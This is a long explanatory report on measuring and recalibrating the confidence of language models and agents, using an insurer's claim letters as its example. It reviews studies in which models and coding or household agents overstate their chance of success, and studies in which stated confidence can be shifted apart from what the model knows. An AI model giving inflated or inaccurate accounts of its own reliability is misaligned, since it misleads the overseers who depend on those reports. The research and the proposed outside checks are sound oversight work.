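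The grouping step can also make errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year and others the exact date. The method put these in different groups and flagged the answer as doubtful, although they were all compatible.

Agreement can also underestimate how often the model is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports more than 650 tests with 50 sampled answers per question. When models trained only to predict text had to answer directly, the most common answer's share of the samples matched accuracy well. When the same models reasoned step by step through school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Models with further training as assistants were often overconfident instead.

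The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Lin and colleagues estimate about ten full answers per question, plus implication checks, which can grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 calls to the smaller model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples by using a Bayesian estimate of the entropy instead of simple counting. Even so, an insurer may prefer to use repeated sampling only for letters in which a mistake would be expensive.

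A confidence estimate can also combine agreement among repeated answers with other signals. Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on four models and four question-answering settings. No method was best everywhere, but those that combined several signals did well in most conditions.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. To build one, the insurer would ask the model questions with known answers, save the activations, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the results. Scoring a new letter then takes almost no extra computation. But only someone who runs the model can record its activations, so an insurer that buys answers from a closed supplier can't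 use this method.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor that works before the model has answered. They added an extra output to the model and trained the two together to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. This estimates what Yang and colleagues call capability.

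The predictor transferred unevenly to other subjects. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on completing the last word of a story. Training it on all these subjects and arithmetic raised the last two figures to 0.881 and 0.853. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler probe, which had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse on types of question missing from its training data. A probe trained on car claims may therefore perform poorly on flood claims.

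*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, so it needs no graded answers. The insurer would need to sample repeated answers to build the probe, but not to use it. The probe would probably miss errors that the model repeats across answers, because semantic entropy misses them too.

Calibration can hold up better than discrimination when the subject changes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained four probes on questions about ordinary photographs, then applied them to financial charts without adjustment. The two best-calibrated probes had ECEs between 0.043 and 0.230, compared with 0.248 to 0.581 for the three methods that used no training. One of these probes had also been trained to respond to whether the model used the image, by comparing the model's activations with and without it. This probe gave lower confidence to answers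 the model had produced while ignoring the chart.

The same two probes ranked answers less well than P(True) on the English and Chinese questions mentioned above, with AUROCs between 0.506 and 0.619. No method had the highest AUROC in more than 8 of the 20 combinations of model and test. An insurer with no graded claims might still prefer a probe, because its confidence scores are closer to real frequencies without recalibration. With graded claims, P(True) may be the better starting point, since recalibration can correct its inflated scores.

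### A separate model trained to predict correctness

An insurer without access to token probabilities or activations can train a second model to judge the first one's answers. Hayes and colleagues built such a model and named it Pinocchio. It takes a question and an answer, optionally with the names of the answering model and the question set, and produces one token that means "correct" or "incorrect". If the raw numbers it computes for these two tokens are z₁ and z₀, the confidence score is

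P(correct) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

The main difficulty was finding enough mistakes to learn from, because the strongest models answer most standard test questions correctly. Hayes and colleagues chose 20 question sets, most of them hard enough that strong models often fail. More than half of the sets included images. They collected 32,419 graded responses from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on these responses, which took two to three hours on four graphics processors. The fine-tuned model scores an answer in about a tenth of a second. A version a tenth of the size performed about as well.

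They tested Pinocchio on 1,953 responses to questions that it had not seen in training.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Length of the response | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence and length together | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
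| A language model as judge, without training | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Semantic entropy from a stand-in model | 0.467 | 0.340 | 0.266 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio, a model trained on thousands of graded answers, ranked answers far better than any other method in the table. The judge, a second model asked for its opinion without such training, did barely better than chance, even though it also received the question and the answer.

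The figure of 0.610 for stated confidence probably describes three older models, since Hayes and colleagues list only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 when they break these 1,953 responses down by model. A newer model's stated confidence could be better or worse. Pinocchio did almost as well on newer models in a separate test, with an AUROC of 0.852 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Part of Pinocchio's advantage comes from recognising which questions are hard. When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of the question set and the answering model, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. When they compared only answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, it was 0.726. Pinocchio therefore does distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but less well than the 0.863 suggests. Insurance claims don't come from named question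 sets, so an insurer should expect an AUROC below 0.863.

Pinocchio also worked on models it had not been trained on. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 across thirteen of them, from eight organisations, and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the training had finished. This transfer depended on varied training data. A version trained only on the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding responses from three weaker models raised that to 0.814. An insurer could therefore change model suppliers without retraining Pinocchio.

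The semantic entropy row in the table is not a fair test of repeated sampling. Sampling closed models many times was too expensive, so Hayes and colleagues took five answers per question from a small open-weight model and used the disagreement among them to judge the other models' answers. They later ran a direct test on 700 hard questions, sampling answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B itself. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.476 with ten answers per question and 0.477 with 40. The best sampling method they tried reached 0.574, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. Semantic entropy was also near chance on hard questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.489.

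The same procedure worked on easier questions with short answers, where its AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.740 on three sets. Hayes and colleagues give two reasons why it failed on hard questions. A model may follow the same wrong line of reasoning every time, so its wrong answers agree. And the small model that checks whether two answers imply each other was trained on pairs of short sentences, so it works poorly on several paragraphs of reasoning. More samples won't fix either problem, though better grouping might fix the second.

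The direct test also somewhat overstates Pinocchio's advantage. The 700 questions came from seven sets of very different difficulty, and pooling them rewards a method for telling an easy set from a hard one. The plain average of the AUROCs within each set is about 0.75 for Pinocchio, 0.63 for the best sampling method and 0.47 for semantic entropy, though some of the AUROCs within sets rest on only two or three correct answers. Pinocchio still leads, but by about half as much as in the pooled results. Repeated sampling remains a reasonable choice for short factual replies to customers, but the insurer would do better with a trained judge for long decisions that depend on several steps of reasoning.

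Pinocchio also has weaknesses. It has to be trained on answers that someone can grade, and all its training data was in English. Of the 1,953 responses, 48 were wrong despite a score above 0.9. These errors were concentrated in questions about images, where the text was fluent but misdescribed the picture, which is a concern for an insurer whose model assesses photographs of damage. Hayes and colleagues also tried to score individual steps of reasoning and got an AUROC of 0.53, so Pinocchio can't yet show where an agent's work went wrong.

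### Recalibration

Most of these scores need adjusting before an insurer can set a threshold on them. Recalibration fits a function that converts each raw score into a probability, using labelled examples (past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong). It leaves the model unchanged. Three methods are common.

**Temperature scaling** applies to a model that computes a raw number, or logit, zₖ for each possible class k. It divides every logit by the same constant T before converting them into probabilities:

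P(class k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two classes and T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 stays the same. The analyst chooses the T that gives the highest overall probability to the correct classes in the labelled examples. Dividing by T never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

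Adjusting one parameter is often enough to correct a model's calibration. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of an image classifier with 100 classes from 0.165 to 0.013 this way. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 0.255 because it fitted chance patterns in the 5,000 labelled images. Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected an assistant model's calibration on three tests.

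**Platt scaling** has two parameters. It converts a raw score s into

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

and chooses a and b in the same way as T. Take the insurer's Model C, whose decisions were right 95% of the time when scored at 0.99 and 20% of the time when scored at 0.90. With a = 48.1 and b = −44.7, Platt scaling turns these scores into 0.95 and 0.20, which are the calibrated scores of Model B. Temperature scaling couldn't do this, because with two classes it never moves a score from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling also works on scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy, where a would be negative.

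**Isotonic regression** doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the function f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

on the labelled examples, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, on the condition that f never decreases as the score rises. The result is a staircase. Suppose the insurer has 100 claims at each of three scores, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the system was right on 60%, 75% and 70% of them. The last two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and assigns 0.60, 0.725 and 0.725. Such freedom makes it easier to fit accidents in a small sample, and the usual advice is to have about a thousand labelled examples.

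In the table above, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.610, because it kept the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.644. It can do this because it merges some scores, which turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties, and ties count as half correct. However, it can't separate answers that started with the same score.

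This helps the insurer very little, as the Brier scores show. About 53% of the responses in the test were correct, so a constant confidence of 0.53 would have scored about 0.249. Stated confidence after Platt scaling scored 0.232, only a little better, and Pinocchio scored 0.164. Pinocchio's ECE of 0.107 was three times that of the Platt-scaled scores, but Pinocchio would be much better for deciding which letters to send to a clerk.

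Pinocchio's calibration error is also the easier problem to fix. On four open-weight models missing from its training, it had an overall AUROC of 0.810 but an ECE of 0.259. Hayes and colleagues then recalibrated it separately for each model with 100 labelled responses and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 25 random splits. The average ECE fell to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression, which did well despite the small sample. They also ran an experiment that left whole subjects out of the training data, then recalibrated on about 100 labels from each. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080. Recalibration didn't restore the ranking, which was still worse on the unfamiliar subjects.

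A clerk could mark 100 letters in a few days, so it is practical for an insurer to recalibrate when it changes its model. But 100 labels are too few to confirm that a high threshold is safe. If 30 of those letters have a score of 0.95, a well-calibrated model would be expected to make one or two mistakes on them, but a model with a true accuracy of only 90% would still make two or fewer mistakes about 40% of the time. The labels must also come from the kind of claims the insurer now receives, because a correction fitted to last year's claims may not suit this year's.

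## What a model's own statement of confidence tracks

A model that writes "I am 90% sure" generates the number one token at a time, like any other text, and that process doesn't ensure that the number matches how often the model is right. The number might restate the token probabilities, come from a separate assessment of the answer, or just be the kind of number people write after an answer. This matters to an insurer that buys a closed model, because a stated confidence may be the only score it can get from a single reply.

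### How a model arrives at the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when a model computes its confidence and what the number is based on. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, their employer. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given, a line break, and a request to rate its confidence, in that order.

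A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. At the line break, the model therefore has the answer but not yet the request. If the activations there already influence the later rating, the model must have assessed its answer before anyone asked. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by interfering with the activations in four ways:

- They pushed the activations at one token towards those typical of high-confidence or low-confidence answers. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence. One token later, it had no effect.
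- They overwrote the answer with averaged activations, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had less effect.
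- They prevented the last token before the rating from drawing on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, cutting that token off from the line break changed about 21%.

The model seems to assess its answer as it finishes writing, store the result and retrieve it when asked for its confidence. This is probably not the only mechanism, since restoring the line break recovered only part of the confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in all but one of the tests, in a reasoning model.

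The stored assessment is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Although it drew on more information, stated confidence was worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.71) than the answer's average token probability (0.75).

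### Why the number is too high

A model's activations can also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first explained 55% of the variation and the second explained 85%. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 would mean perpendicular ones.

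Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a usable signal of its accuracy but does not express it in its stated confidence. That may be too strong, because two probes with perpendicular patterns can still give correlated predictions, and Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that stated confidence can carry some of the signal. Their other experiments support a weaker claim, that stated confidence can change independently of the information in the model. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86% by adding a fixed pattern to its activations.

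A model's stated confidence seems to track accuracy even less well when the model gives it in the same reply as the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the pattern for high confidence was mildly aligned with the pattern for high accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. An insurer could try asking for the confidence in a separate request, which costs little, and compare the two methods on past claims.

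Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. Whenever an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, kept every other word the same, and measured how far the model's preference shifted between high ratings (70 and above) and low ones (30 and below). They then focused on the cases in which the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

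Comparing the two versions gave an estimate of how much each internal connection contributed to the inflated rating. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. A few components in the middle and later layers produced most of the effect, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of Llama's ten most influential components with an average, the model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger correction probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers along with the overconfidence. They found a similar set of components in a model with 7 billion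 parameters, but nobody has yet shown that the largest commercial models work this way.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's confidence is about a whole task. Before the insurer lets an agent settle a car claim, it wants to know the probability that the agent will get every step right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The average task required 107 lines of code across four files, and automated tests checked whether the result worked.

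For each task, one copy of a model did the work and another estimated the probability of success. Before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In a final version, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
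|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice as high as their actual rates. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

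The models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser gave itself a 45% chance of success, because it might not find the exact name of the setting. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, however, the differences in AUROC are not statistically significant, and most of the scores are hard to distinguish from chance.

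Confidence usually fell during the work, but the fall was not a useful warning of failure. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point. It fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed. An insurer that stopped its agent whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned tasks that were going to succeed.

The bug-hunting prompt improved calibration for all three models. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would improve calibration because the estimates were too high, while lowering them more on failed tasks would also add information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the shift was nearly uniform: estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates achieved a much lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30) without the bug hunt, which raised the cost of an estimate from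 $0.23 to $0.52.

For the other two models, the prompt may have added information. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18, though these differences could also be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). In one failed task, an ordinary review gave a small change an 85% chance of success. The bug hunt gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

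### Newer agents

Developers have since replaced all three models, but overconfidence has persisted in newer agents. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On 100 tasks, the estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, and by 22 and 38 points for two models with 9 billion parameters. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

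GLM-5.2's estimates had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set, better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. They are not yet useful for choosing tasks, because a constant estimate of 73%, GLM-5.2's actual success rate, would have scored 0.20 or lower. Estimates made from a task description alone can also mislead. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the weaker of the small models both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none.

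The most recent results are more encouraging about ranking. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, controlled a figure in a simulated home. They attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread, then lying down. Sometimes the simulator made an action fail, for example by causing the figure to drop what it was holding. Before, during and after each task, the models reported which requirements they had met or would meet, and how confident they were in the report.

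The models were generally overconfident at every stage. One detected that the figure's hand was empty, yet reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress on eating the bread, which was lying on the floor. Their confidence was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 for predictions before a task and 0.69 to 0.86 for reports after it. Unlike in the coding study, AUROC was higher after the task than before it for five of the eight models. All eight were right more often afterwards. Recalibration on other tasks reduced every model's ECE.

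Some of the improvement in ranking may come from the tasks. Unlike the coding tasks, which were all hard, these ranged from waving a hand to long sequences of actions, so a model can score well by recognising the easy ones.

On long tasks, it also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through, though only 31% of the tasks went on to succeed. For one of the models, confidence predicted failure poorly early on and much better near the end. This held whether the model gave the number with each action, after its reasoning or in a separate reply. A late warning could still stop the insurer's agent from releasing a payment, but the work already done would be lost.

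Other signals can predict a coding agent's failures better than its stated confidence does. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) trained a small separate model to imitate an agent and used its predictions of the agent's text to estimate the risk of failure. This estimate had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. Pinocchio, the separately trained judge, had a similar advantage over stated confidence on exam questions.

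### How the method of asking changes the result

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that a comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities can depend more on the method than on the model. They tested five open-weight models on each of four question sets. They kept each answer's stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probabilities.

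When only the question preceded the answer, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When the prompt that had produced the answer preceded it, their AUROC rose to 0.757. The average token-based score also rose from 0.15 to 0.73, although the answers were identical. Changing the preceding text changed which score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations, and which ranked answers better in 8. The narrow lead of token probabilities in Gemma, 0.75 to 0.71, might therefore not hold with a different prompt.

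The wording of an answer also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the models' replies and had the models fill in their confidence. On trivia questions, the models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence in the data set's standard form than in another accepted form. But they gave a correct answer only 6 points more, on average, than a plausible wrong one. In 22% of these pairs of correct and wrong answers, the wrong answer received higher confidence, and in 46% the two were equal.

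A better prompt can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source. Its redesigned prompts improved calibration for every model. An insurer should therefore choose its prompt first, then set its threshold using answers collected with that prompt. If it later rewords the prompt, it needs to check the threshold again.

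### Few numbers, few thresholds

Models tend to repeat a few numbers when they state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values over the whole data set, and more than half of its confidence ratings were exactly 95%. They saw the same pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and using a scale from 0 to 9 did not remove it.

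This leaves few places to put a threshold. Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy after rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its labels. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. An insurer with the same pattern of scores and a target of 98% would have to send its clerks 397 of every 1,000 claims instead of 236, because the 161 extra claims all have the same score.

Merdjanovska and colleagues fill in the gaps with the probabilities of the digits. Instead of taking "95" at face value, they calculate

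confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the tens digit a probability of 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the units digit a probability of 0.8 of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The confidence is then 87 + 4 = 91%, not 95%. Another answer that also reads "95" might come out at 94%.

With this method, the film reviews received at least 630 different scores, and rejecting 28.1% of the labels was enough to reach 98% accuracy. The average AUROC over four data sets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main gain is a wider choice of thresholds. The method needs token probabilities, so an insurer that receives only text can't use it.

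### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Hu and colleagues found no calibration results in any of the major reports developers have published since GPT-4, so the evidence comes from outside tests, most of them small.

Several of these tests show large improvements. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match pieces of writing to the ages of their authors. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 86% confidence and 25% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, averaged 64% confidence and 63% accuracy, and it sometimes declined to answer because nobody could reliably tell the author's age. DeepSeek V4, also recent, was highly confident despite low accuracy. This suggests that progress depends on the developer as well as the date.

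*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a similar change within weeks. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Of the leading models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about 6 points. The July models also showed the largest differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.

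ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest.

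A model that is well calibrated on one task can be overconfident on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 questions about credit memos, committee minutes and other financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits and authors' ages, stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers when it received only the relevant documents. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but its accuracy was 83%. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. It was right on 95% of the answers it rated at 90% or above and on 65% of those it rated between 80% and 89%.

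The size of this overconfidence is uncertain, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that used a different format. When the agents had to find the relevant documents among many others, six models together stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. Under a revised grading, the figure fell to about 50%. Either figure would be a problem for an insurer that acted on every decision with a stated confidence above 80.

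### Whether self-report can be the only safeguard

Kaddour and colleagues argue against naive reliance on an agent's assessment of its own work, and Sánchez argues that self-reported confidence is no substitute for evidence that someone else can check. The case for their view has three premises:

1. The gap in knowledge that causes an error can also affect the model's assessment of it.
2. Training can change the stated number without changing what the model knows.
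3. The number may not separate right answers from wrong ones.

If these are true, an operator needs at least one safeguard that does not depend on the model's opinion of itself.

The first premise holds for a model that learned the excess from an outdated policy, because it will check its figure against the same wrong memory. Kim and Kang found slight evidence of this. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer slightly more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. But not every mistake comes from missing knowledge. The bug hunts found real flaws that an ordinary review had missed, and the better models in *ConfidenceBench* stated low confidence on questions they had no way to answer. A model can therefore recognise some of its errors, though the errors it misses are the most likely to pass the threshold.

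The steering experiments indirectly support the claim about training. Miao and Ungar changed the model's stated confidence by altering its activations while it was only rating itself, so there is no reason to assume that training always moves confidence and knowledge together. How training affects them in practice is a separate question. Training can also make the stated number better reflect what the model knows, which may be what happened between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. The insurer can't tell from the number alone whether training made it more accurate or only shifted it, and the supplier may change it with the next update.

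Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on some tasks but not others. It was close to useless on the hard coding tasks, and the insurer couldn't use it to sort GPT-5.6 Sol's answers because the model rated every one above 90. It worked fairly well in the simulated home and on the multiple-choice questions. An operator can only find out whether it works on its own task by comparing the stated confidence with known outcomes.

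Recalibration can correct an inflated confidence figure, which is the strongest objection to this argument, but it requires labelled outcomes from outside the model. Even an insurer that relies on recalibrated self-reports is therefore already using a second source of information, and it should keep collecting that information after the system goes live.

A second model is only a partly independent check on the first. Kaddour and colleagues compared the predictions the three models made before attempting the tasks. All three agreed on whether the attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Sánchez found that models from six developers tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of the pattern depended on how the answers were graded.

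Stated confidence is still worth collecting because it needs only text and can help when combined with other signals. But the insurer's other checks should draw on something the model didn't produce. Sánchez proposes that each claim in an answer come with a "receipt", a reference to a source that a third party can open and verify. For a letter about a £250 excess, the receipt would cite the page of the customer's current policy that gives the figure. A clerk or a simple program can compare the letter with that page, however confident the model was.

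## How training creates overconfidence and how it can reduce it

A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage called post-training, its developer trains it to act as an assistant, reason or use tools. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, but it can also raise the model's confidence on tasks where its accuracy has not improved.

### What post-training does to calibration

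In one form of post-training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 documented that this stage made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who cite that report, add that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before such training. Training on human preferences can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. If a customer insists that her insurance policy covers floods, the model may become more confident that it does, regardless of its terms.

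Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the standard version, which can be called correctness-only training, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured models' stated confidence before and after correctness-only training. The table shows the ECE on tasks similar to the training data and on other tasks.

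| Model and training data | Similar tasks, before | Similar tasks, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
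| Llama-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On similar tasks, the ECE fell in all five cases, mainly because confidence was already very high and accuracy rose towards it. In the first row, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures match a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Recalibration could lower that 100% to 63%, but every answer would still have the same confidence, so an insurer couldn't use it to choose which answers to check.

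On other tasks, the ECE rose in all five cases. The first model became more confident on these tasks while its accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), so it became more overconfident. The last two models also became less accurate, by four to five percentage points.

These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol because they don't have access to the version from before reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol had low calibration error in some tests, which suggests that post-training doesn't always leave a model overconfident.

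### Tests that reward guessing

The way developers score models also encourages overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining even when p is 0.01. A developer who trains for a high score therefore trains the model to guess.

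Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe it as a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. With a 0.6 chance, it loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should abstain.

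In the first example, about the insurer, the system was right on 570 of the 600 claims with a score of 0.95 and on 230 of the other 400.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong decision | Score for deciding all 1,000 | Score for deciding only the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 570 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 600 | 540 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 200 | 480 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1,000 | 300 |

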